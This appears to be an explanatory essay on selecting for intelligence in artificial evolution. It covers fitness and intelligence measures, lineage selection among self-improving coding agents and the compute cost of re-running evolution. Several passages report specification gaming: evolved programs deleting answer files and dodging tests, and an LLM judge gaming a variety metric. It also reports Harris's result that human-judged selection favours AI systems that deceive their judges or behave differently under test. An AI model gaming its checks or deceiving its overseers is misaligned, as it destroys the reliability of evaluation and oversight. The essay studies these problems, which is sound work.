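Nobody has written a satisfactory formula for interest, and several recent systems use a language model to judge what is interesting. The rationale is that these models were trained on a great deal of what people found worth writing about. OMNI-EPIC uses them as models of human interest. Habitats does so more informally, asking the Mutator for "interesting and diverse behaviors" without defining either word.

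Earle and colleagues tested how well such judges replace people. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles both text and images, choose parents, publish pictures and rate them, as the users had done. Each run produced 2,000 published pictures. The model found recognisable objects, but its collections contained dozens of near-copies of the same few shapes, and it kept choosing the same pictures as parents. Human users took bigger leaps and scored higher on most measures of quality and variety.

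Replacing a quarter of the model's choices during breeding with random ones increased variety without making the pictures less recognisable. The researchers also gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities, such as someone searching for the colour of dry terracotta. This raised one measure of variety slightly above the human level, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures were now noisy, uninterpretable patterns. The measure relied on captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote, and the noisy pictures apparently received very varied captions. This was unintended specification gaming, in which a search without a goal found a weakness in the measure.

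Better models may make better judges, but the evidence is mixed. In Habitats, the strongest model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, produced by far the most diverse card games. In the Picbreeder experiment, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro because it focused too narrowly on perfecting particular pictures.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would have been trained on human writing, so the search would start with a large part of what evolution had to produce from nothing. That is no problem for an engineer who wants to build on existing AI. But the engineer would also need another way to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignored the goal when selecting robots, but the program still had to check whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal to detect that the maze was solved. A search that happened to produce general intelligence would need a similar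 check, and intelligence is much harder to check for than a position in a maze.

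## Judging which run is becoming more intelligent

Someone running many simulations needs to check for intelligence long before any of them succeeds, because computing time is limited and most runs will probably lead nowhere. They have to decide which individuals breed, which lineages get more of a run's computing time, and which runs to stop. A score that suits one of these decisions may not suit another. An individual's score has to be quick to compute, because a run may calculate it millions of times. A lineage's value depends on what its future members will do, which nobody can observe yet. Runs may have used different worlds and rules, so comparing their own fitness scores can be meaningless.

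### One score for intelligence

The most ambitious score for individuals is universal intelligence, the formal measure that Legg and Hutter proposed. It is meant to apply to any agent from any run:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
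- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

Suppose that only three environments existed, with these invented complexities and rewards:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Basic learner | Learner with memory |
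|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button that pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Win at chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | 0.0002 | 0.125 | 0.141 |

The chess program plays perfectly and still comes last. Legg and Hutter expect the same of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this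 appeal to Occam's razor.

Because of the weights, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less also determine almost the entire score, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could become much better at something as complicated as running a company, and its universal intelligence would hardly change.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there is no general method for calculating K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will stop.

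K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. But the complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. If the reference machine had a built-in chess instruction that reduced the complexity of chess to 2 bits, and the other two environments stayed the same, the chess program would score 0.25 and beat both learners.

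Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called the measure "entirely subjective". Requiring the reference machine to be simple doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity has to be measured on some other machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this objection to several similar proposals. A designer who selects for universal intelligence therefore still decides what to select for by choosing the reference machine.

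### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a working test. They generated random programs, used each one as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. This sampling applies the formula's weights without anyone calculating K, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it. The earlier C-test did calculate complexities, and needed to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one with 15 symbols.

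Their reference machine ran a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, to avoid getting stuck on programs that never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

With 100,000 rounds of interaction per environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent came last, simple learners came in the middle, and MC-AIXI, an approximation of the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, came first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Which agent looks most intelligent therefore depends partly on the length of the test, which was one of leplen's worries. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness tried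 only one basic design.

Unlike a goal-only fitness function, this test can rank weak agents, so evolution might be able to improve them gradually. Whether this would lead to general intelligence is unknown, because Legg and Veness tested only agents that people had designed. Selection might just produce agents that are good at tiny programs. The test is also too slow to score every newborn in a large population, since trying one agent on 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion interactions.

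### High scores without the ability

Faster tests cover much less, and candidates often evolve to score well on them without developing the ability the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them, and many of these anecdotes describe this kind of specification gaming.

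When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking creatures, he scored each one on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how high the creature's lowest block rose, and evolution produced a heavy head on a long pole, which scored almost ten times better than the real jumpers by tipping over and swinging its foot into the air.

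Evolved programs can game a fitness measure even when it is based on competition. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Gaming can also ruin the score for a whole population. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate with automatic tests. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared each output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and the other candidates all got perfect scores, so the scores could no longer be used to select among them.

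Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection is better evidence of how gaming happens than of how often it happens. The researchers in these stories fixed most of the problems once they noticed them. Gaming is easy to notice when a creature that should be jumping falls over, but harder to notice when the creature is supposed to be learning.

In one experiment, researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the answers every generation so that evolution could not build them into the networks. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. Food and poison always alternated, so a network needed only to reverse its last result. Its score looked like successful learning until the researchers examined the network. Shuffling the order of the objects solved the problem.

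The mix of tasks in a test suite can favour specialists. Suppose a suite has 60 mazes and four tasks from each of ten other kinds. A specialist that solves every maze and nothing else scores 60 out of 100, while a generalist that solves half the tasks of every kind scores 50. Averaging within each kind and then across kinds reverses the ranking, giving the specialist about 9 percent and the generalist 50.

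Balancing the suite doesn't stop candidates from memorising it. The answers to 100 fixed yes-or-no questions take up 100 bits. If each answer has its own gene, every correct one raises the score, so evolving the answer key is the easy OneMax problem from the bit-string examples. The (1+1) algorithm would need at most about 1,400 tries on average to find the key. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it worked across a wide enough range of environments, but this answer key works only for the 100 questions in the test.

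### Choosing lineages

Even an accurate score measures only what an individual can do now. In Avida, for example, some of the steps that led to EQU lowered the score.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, analyses how present fitness and long-run success can differ. In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and a lineage's size is multiplied in each generation by its members' average fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is four times as large as B's after one generation, but after ten generations A's lineage has a size of 4 and B's has grown to 512. Long-run success depends on the geometric mean of a lineage's average fitness over all generations, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. It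 is 1 for A and 2 for B.

A similar mismatch occurs in ordinary evolution when mutations are frequent. A population on a tall, narrow fitness peak keeps producing mutant offspring with low fitness, so a population on a lower but broader peak can displace it. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, called "survival of the flattest".

A search can estimate a lineage's future from its existing descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) does this with coding agents. Each agent is a language model with software that lets it edit and test code, and it produces children by editing that software. Earlier systems favored parents with high scores on coding benchmarks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) justifies this by arguing that self-improvement is a coding task, so better coders should be better at improving themselves.

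Wang and colleagues instead try to estimate an agent's clade-metaproductivity, the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. A clade is an agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed so far, as in this invented example:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
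| Agent A | 12 of 20 passed | 10 of 40 passed | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 passed | 28 of 40 passed | 36 of 60 (60%) |

A search based only on individual scores would breed from A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually breed from B. For each agent, it draws a random value from the range of pass rates that fit the results so far, then chooses the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it still gets chosen occasionally.

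After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's estimates correlated with the best average score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests.

| System and basis of its estimate | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks: weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot: weighted | Unweighted |
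|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade's results | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants did, never accounting for more than about 20 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). The clade's results were a better guide, although on SWE-bench Verified the advantage almost disappears in the unweighted figures. The researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate didn't include the result it was meant to predict. But each system's correlations come from its own search, so the rows don't compare the estimates on the same agents.

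The clade estimate also can't be used to pick out a promising new agent, because an agent without descendants has only its own results. The search has to produce descendants from it before there is any evidence about its lineage.

In a search limited to 800 test evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 40 percent to 56.7 percent on the 60 tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent. The difference is only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Part of this saving came from creating and testing agents in parallel.

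Selecting for present ability can still improve a lineage's potential. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that pursued better task performance and, without being told to, developed ways to measure their own results and accumulate knowledge across generations. The positive correlations for agents' own scores also fit this. Selecting by lineage doesn't require a second fitness function, because the benchmark stays the same and an agent gets credit for its descendants' results.

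### Choosing whole runs

A run's own scores can't show whether it is ahead of other runs. If candidates compete only with each other and there are no draws, they win half their games on average, however good they become. In a run that generates its own tasks, a high score may just mean that the tasks are easy. Comparing runs requires a common test, preferably with tasks that none of the runs used for selection.

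All the runs should face the same held-out tasks, so that none of them does better just by getting an easier set. Legg and Veness used the same random programs when comparing two versions of an agent for this reason. The variance of the difference between scores A and B, which measures how much luck affects the comparison, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two runs' scores each have a variance of 4, testing the runs on separate sets of tasks gives the difference between their scores a variance of 8. If testing them on the same tasks gives the scores a covariance of 3, the variance of the difference drops to 2.

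Testing on held-out tasks is a good way to expose memorisation. A candidate that has stored the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions would get only about half of 100 new ones right. In a longer search, Wang and colleagues' agent improved from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then tested it on the 207 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that aren't in SWE-bench Verified. The original agent solved 34.8 percent of them and the evolved agent 40.1 percent, so much of the improvement carried over. The evolved agent's lead over SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, was much less convincing, because SWE-agent solved 39.6 percent with the same language model, only one task fewer.

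But held-out tasks lose their value if a designer keeps using them to choose between runs. The best of many runs may have scored highest by luck, just as the best of many schedules may have. Continuing that run because of its score also turns the test into a fitness function for runs, so the designer needs new tasks to check the winner.

New tasks won't reveal a loophole that they share with the old ones. The networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison would have passed a test with new objects, as long as food and poison still alternated. New coding tasks also can't show whether an agent can do anything other than code. To test generality, a designer has to hold out whole kinds of task and vary features that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which objects appear.

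Even an unfamiliar task may not require the ability it was meant to test. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that had to write programs in obscure languages, including BF. The strongest agents often wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the required code. When the researchers made them write directly in two of the obscure languages, their scores fell sharply. The workaround is arguably a sign of intelligence, but a high score on this test doesn't mean that an agent has learned to write in the new language.

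A held-out test also measures present ability, so it can underestimate a run that is about to improve. The clade estimate could in principle help too, because a run that starts with one agent is that agent's clade. But Wang and colleagues tested the estimate only for choosing agents within a run, and using it to compare runs would require tests whose scores mean the same thing in every run.

### When people are the judges

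Human judges can notice tricks that an automatic test misses, and they don't need a complete definition of intelligence. But if their approval decides which AI systems get to reproduce, selection also favours systems that are good at deceiving them. Harris proves a version of this under strong assumptions:

- Programs design their successors along a branching tree. They never return to an earlier design, and separate lineages don't combine their code.
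- People control fitness by deciding how much computing each program's descendants receive.
- The fitness that programs can reach has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself.
- Capability and deception make separate contributions to fitness, which add up, and neither affects how programs pass on the other.

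Without locked copies, fitness doesn't have to rise. A program could design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and fitness could fall to zero. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has already reached. Under the assumptions about locking and limited fitness, Harris proves that the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach.

Suppose a program's score is the sum of up to 10 points for capability and up to 4 for deceiving the judges. Only a program with the maximum of both can score 14, so as the population's average score approaches 14, its average for deception has to approach 4. Selection doesn't trade deception for capability in this model, because a program can have both in full.

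The result depends heavily on the assumption that deception increases fitness overall. If judges caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness overall, the same mathematics would favour honest programs. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs and any adaptation to the judges' behaviour. Real systems might get better at deception as they became more capable, which would make it harder to catch.

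Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective automatic tests. This would remove the specific pressure to deceive people, but not specification gaming in general. The advice is easier to follow for coding than for general intelligence, which has no complete automatic test. Automatic tests can also select for candidates that behave differently when being tested.

Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, Ofria's system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match those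 in the main population. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some organisms passed the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. That worked because a computer can measure replication directly, whereas a judge has to infer intelligence from behaviour.

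## What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that repeating evolution on computers without shortcuts was far out of reach. Their conclusion holds up, although the low end of their estimate seems to contain a mistake.

### The 2012 estimate

The calculation starts with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because an engineer with electricity doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. This leaves out most of life. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects. Shulman and Bostrom then combine three numbers:

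1. The number of neurons alive at one time. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. This is probably too high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.
2. The number of arithmetic operations per second that it takes to simulate one neuron, which depends on how detailed the simulation is.
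3. The speed-up needed to fit a billion years into one year, which is 10⁹.

Multiplying them gives the speed of the computer. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the total number of operations.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
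| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of computing speeds from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, a simulated neuron would have to use only one operation about every 17 minutes, and they don't describe any model that crude.

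The correction strengthens their argument. They wrote that even a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by about 10¹⁵, to almost 10³¹ operations per second, which is about a thousandth of 10³⁴.

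In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated a total of 10⁴¹ operations, nearly the same as the corrected low end. Cotra multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first animals with neurons by 10²⁵ operations per second for all their nervous systems. That is like allowing one operation per second for each neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. *Grokking Bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, lists this "evolution anchor" as one of six guesses at what it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra treated it as an upper bound and expected the real requirement to be much lower. Ahuja and Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* that the forecast assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

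### Comparison with the computers of 2026

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, gives estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4 and almost 10²⁷ for training GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's total is about 100 trillion times the GPT-6 Astra figure. The most detailed neuron model would need about 4 × 10²⁴ times as many operations as training GPT-6 Astra.

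PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 of these chips online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If each chip ran continuously at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster would need about ten trillion years to complete the least demanding version of the 2012 calculation.

In theory, growth in computing could close such a gap within decades. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and at that rate a 100-trillion-fold increase would take 20 years. But training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, the same increase would take 27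 years. Energy is likely to limit growth first. Bhatia reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, so it would grow about a millionfold in 20 years.

Starting later in evolution would reduce the work. There were fewer than 10⁷ humans before farming, with under 10¹¹ neurons each. If that many neurons had been active throughout the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, simulating them at one operation per second each would take about 2 × 10³² operations. This is still 200,000 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training, and the search would have to start with something like an ape's brain.

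### How far the cost could fall

A successful search would not have to be as wasteful as natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they say no one knows whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Paul Christiano was more specific in the 2014 LessWrong discussion where leplen raised the fitness problem. He suggested three kinds of saving:

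- Gradients could save as much as ten orders of magnitude. Evolution learns whether a change helps by trying it. Testing changes to a million adjustable numbers one at a time takes a million evaluations, whereas gradient descent can calculate all million effects for roughly the work of a few.
- Faster evaluation could save about five. In a carefully designed environment, an hour might reveal as much about a person's fitness as nature learns from a whole life.
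- Better mutation could save a few more, by using the best mutation rate, choosing more promising changes and taking past performance into account.

Cutting the computation by eighteen orders of magnitude would bring the least demanding version down to about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a tenth of Bhatia's estimate for GPT-3.5. The most demanding version would still need four million times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. Christiano gave more than a 1 percent chance that the project would already have been feasible in 2014 with a clean theoretical understanding of evolution and enough motivation.

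These savings look too large, because most of the neurons in the calculation belong to insects. Gradients save a factor of ten billion only if there are about ten billion parameters to adjust, which is 100,000 for every neuron in a fruit fly. With a thousand per neuron, gradients save at most eight orders of magnitude. A month-long insect life is about 720 hours, so replacing it with an hour-long test saves less than three orders of magnitude. If better mutation saves another three, the total is about 14 orders of magnitude. That leaves 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or three times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training. So even with these smaller savings, computing power might not be the main obstacle.

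However, Christiano's savings all depend on having a score to compute, and leplen replied that nobody knows how to write one. An hour-long test as informative as a lifetime would solve much of that problem. Gradients also need a score that changes smoothly, so they would not help under a goal-only fitness function.

leplen's complaint that the estimate covers only neurons matters more for some neuron models than for others. At one operation per neuron per second, a fruit fly's brain takes only 100,000 operations per second, and simulating its wings, the air and the smell of fruit would almost certainly take more. If the world took a thousand times as much computing as the brain, the total would rise from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴⁴. With the most detailed neurons, the same world would add almost nothing.

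*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* makes a similar criticism. Simulating the surroundings in which animals evolved would take far more computing than storing text or running an Atari game, so 10⁴¹ is a safe upper bound only if a much simpler environment would be enough, as Shulman and Bostrom expect.

### What one success shows about the odds

All these figures are for a single run, on the assumption that it would produce general intelligence. Evolution on Earth did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

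Suppose a million planets have life. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, or 100,000 planets. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 100,000, or ten planets. A visitor who landed on a random one of the million planets and found intelligent life would have strong evidence for the easy hypothesis, because the discovery is 10,000 times as likely if that hypothesis is true. But every civilisation that looks into its own history will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever hypothesis is true. This is an observation selection effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that observers would see the same thing even if the odds were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

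The problem doesn't affect every trait. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* People could easily have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't provide the same evidence, because people could not have evolved on a planet without it.

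Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position, and Shulman and Bostrom consider two leading proposals. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from some reference class of observers, such as members of civilisations. In the example, every member of that class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so someone who began with even odds should keep them.

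Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. If civilisations are all about the same size, the easy hypothesis has 10,000 times as many observers as the hard one, so even odds become 10,000 to 1 in its favour. Shulman illustrates the idea with a radio show that flips a coin and phones one random number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should strongly suspect tails. On this assumption, existing is rather like getting the call. Critics can object that the show picks from people who already exist, whereas there is no pool of people waiting to be brought into existence.

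Because the odds under the hard hypothesis may be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the self-indication assumption outweighs almost any biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. It doesn't favour extremely easy evolution, though, since civilisations would then usually appear earlier than ours did, and aliens might have reached Earth first. Shulman and Bostrom leave the choice between the two assumptions open. A sponsor deciding how many runs to pay for would be unwise to rely on an argument that depends so little on biological evidence.

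The self-sampling assumption lets us use more of the evidence. Human existence guarantees that each necessary step happened once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar happened in other lineages. Octopuses and crows are therefore evidence that fairly complex cognition isn't very hard to evolve once there are nervous systems. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes new studies supporting separate origins of intelligence in birds and mammals. But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, which may have had a very lucky design. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's could also be hard. The lack of a second human-level species is only weak evidence for this, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives extinct.

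### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on a planet that would not remain habitable for much longer. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we should probably have appeared earlier. Carter therefore thought it was probably much longer, so most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved.

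In the model that grew out of this argument, evolution has to pass several "hard steps" in order, each of which would usually take longer than the planet's habitable period. Robin Hanson compared them to locks that a burglar has one hour to open, all by trial and error. If there is one lock and it takes 1,000 hours on average, very few burglars open it within the hour, and those who do take about 30 minutes on average. If it takes a million hours on average, far fewer burglars succeed, but they still take about 30 minutes. The time a success took is therefore almost useless for judging how hard the step was.

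The timing of human evolution is evidence about the number of hard steps. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a successful planet has completed them within the first fraction *f* of its habitable period is about *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period, if it has another 1.1 billion years left. The chance of finishing by then is 80 percent with one hard step, 41 percent with four, 21 percent with seven and about 1 percent with twenty. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven. The evidence against a larger number is weaker if Earth has less time left. With half a billion years remaining, the chance of completing seven steps this early would be 47 percent.

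Few of these steps are likely to be recent. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. This is encouraging for engineers, who can skip the origin of life and perhaps most of the other early steps. But the model can't put a limit on how improbable each step was, and a single step could still make nearly every run fail.

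Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps at all. They argue that the young Earth was unsuitable for humans and for some of the intermediate forms, such as complex cells and animals. On their account, new conditions became available one after another, life evolved fairly quickly to use each of them, and humans appeared "on time", neither early nor late. The paper was first posted as a preprint, and Science Advances published it in February 2025.

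If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution took much of its four billion years because the planet had to change first, and a simulation could skip that delay by starting with the right conditions. Carter's inference would also be much weaker, because the late arrival of humans would have a geological explanation. They present this as a potential alternative and have not ruled out hard steps. Even without hard steps, a programmer might not easily find the right conditions, since the order in which Earth's environments became available may have worked much like a schedule.

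### Paying for the failures

If each run independently has a probability *p* of producing general intelligence, a search needs 1/*p* runs on average. At 3 × 10⁴¹ operations per run, a probability of one in ten gives a total of 3 × 10⁴² operations, and one in a million gives 3 × 10⁴⁷. The same multiplier applies to smaller runs. Even if clever methods reduced a run to the size of GPT-6 Astra's training, a probability of one in a million would mean about 10³³ operations.

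The average number of runs needed for a success can be misleading when nobody knows the odds. Suppose a sponsor thinks each run's chance of success is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a million. The average is then about 500,000 runs, almost entirely because of the one-in-a-million case. But 30 runs have a 48 percent chance of producing at least one success, so a sponsor who can afford 30 might reasonably go ahead.

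The sponsor also learns from failures. If all 30 runs failed, credence in the one-in-ten odds should fall from 50 percent to about 4 percent. No selection effect biases this evidence, because the sponsor exists whether or not the runs succeed. But the evidence applies only to runs of that design, and a different fitness function might have much better odds.

Saving partial successes could make a much larger difference. Suppose a run has three equal parts, each containing a step with a 1 in 100 chance of success. If the designer can check only the final result, the search needs a million full runs on average. If the designer can recognise each success and continue from a saved copy, each part takes 100 attempts on average. Each attempt is a third of a run, so the 300 attempts equal 100 full runs. This takes one ten-thousandth of the computation, for the same reason that finding five blocks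 of bits separately takes fewer attempts than finding them all at once.

A designer can do this only with a test that detects each step as it happens, and an intelligence test might well have missed the first recurrent brain.

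## What today's AI systems show about single objectives

If one simple reward could produce general intelligence by itself, a designer would not need a test for every step along the way. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) come close to claiming that it could. They propose that intelligence, and all the abilities associated with it, arise in agents that maximise a reward in their environment. The usual alternative is to give perception, language, planning and social skill separate objectives, but the designer must then fit the results together.

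The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them in wind and snow, choose hiding places, remember them, and perhaps bluff to stop other squirrels from stealing its food. A kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness would have to recognise dirty plates, and might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

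Silver and colleagues think many different simple rewards would lead to much the same abilities, so the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". This is a stronger claim than that a programmer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. If the stronger claim is right, leplen's question about which fitness functions to use matters less than which world to use them in.

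Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it found new openings and learned to play safely when ahead. This reward resembles a goal-only fitness function, but AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which gave it wins to learn from at the start and harder opponents later.

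### Objections to the hypothesis

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat complains that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. That is a little harsh, given AlphaZero. But one can describe almost any competent behaviour, after the fact, as maximising some reward, so the squirrel example illustrates the hypothesis without testing it.

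Others object to squeezing every goal into one number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, reply directly to Silver and colleagues, and the related journal article, *Scalar reward is not enough*, discusses vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Suppose a robot can work in one of three ways:

| Way of working | Cleanliness | Safety |
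|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

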